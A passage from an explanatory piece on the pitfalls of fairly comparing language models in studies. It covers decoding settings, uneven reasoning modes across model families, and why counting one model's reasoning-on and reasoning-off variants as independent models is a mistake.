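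Using identical settings for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Al Hasan and Biswas had every model choose its most probable next token at each step, which makes results easy to reproduce. DeepSeek advises against this setting for its R1 models because it can cause endless repetition. Using each developer's recommended settings would be closer to how people use the models, but would add another difference between the models being compared.

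Reasoning is particularly hard to equalise across models. Nakao and Takemoto turned it off wherever they could, but Gemini Pro models don't allow this. Those models could reason before acting while the Claude and GPT models could not, so part of any difference between them may come from the reasoning setting. DeepSeek's R1 models also reason before they answer, which may contribute to the gap between R1 32B and Alibaba's version of Qwen2.5 32B.

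Where a model allows both settings, researchers can test it with reasoning on and off and report the results separately, but both sets of results come from the same weights. Enevoldsen and colleagues account for this by treating the two settings as variants of one model, which in turn belongs to one family. A study that tested ten models both ways and counted them as 20 independent models would repeat the mistake of treating related models as independent, and two settings of one model are even more closely related than two models from the same family.
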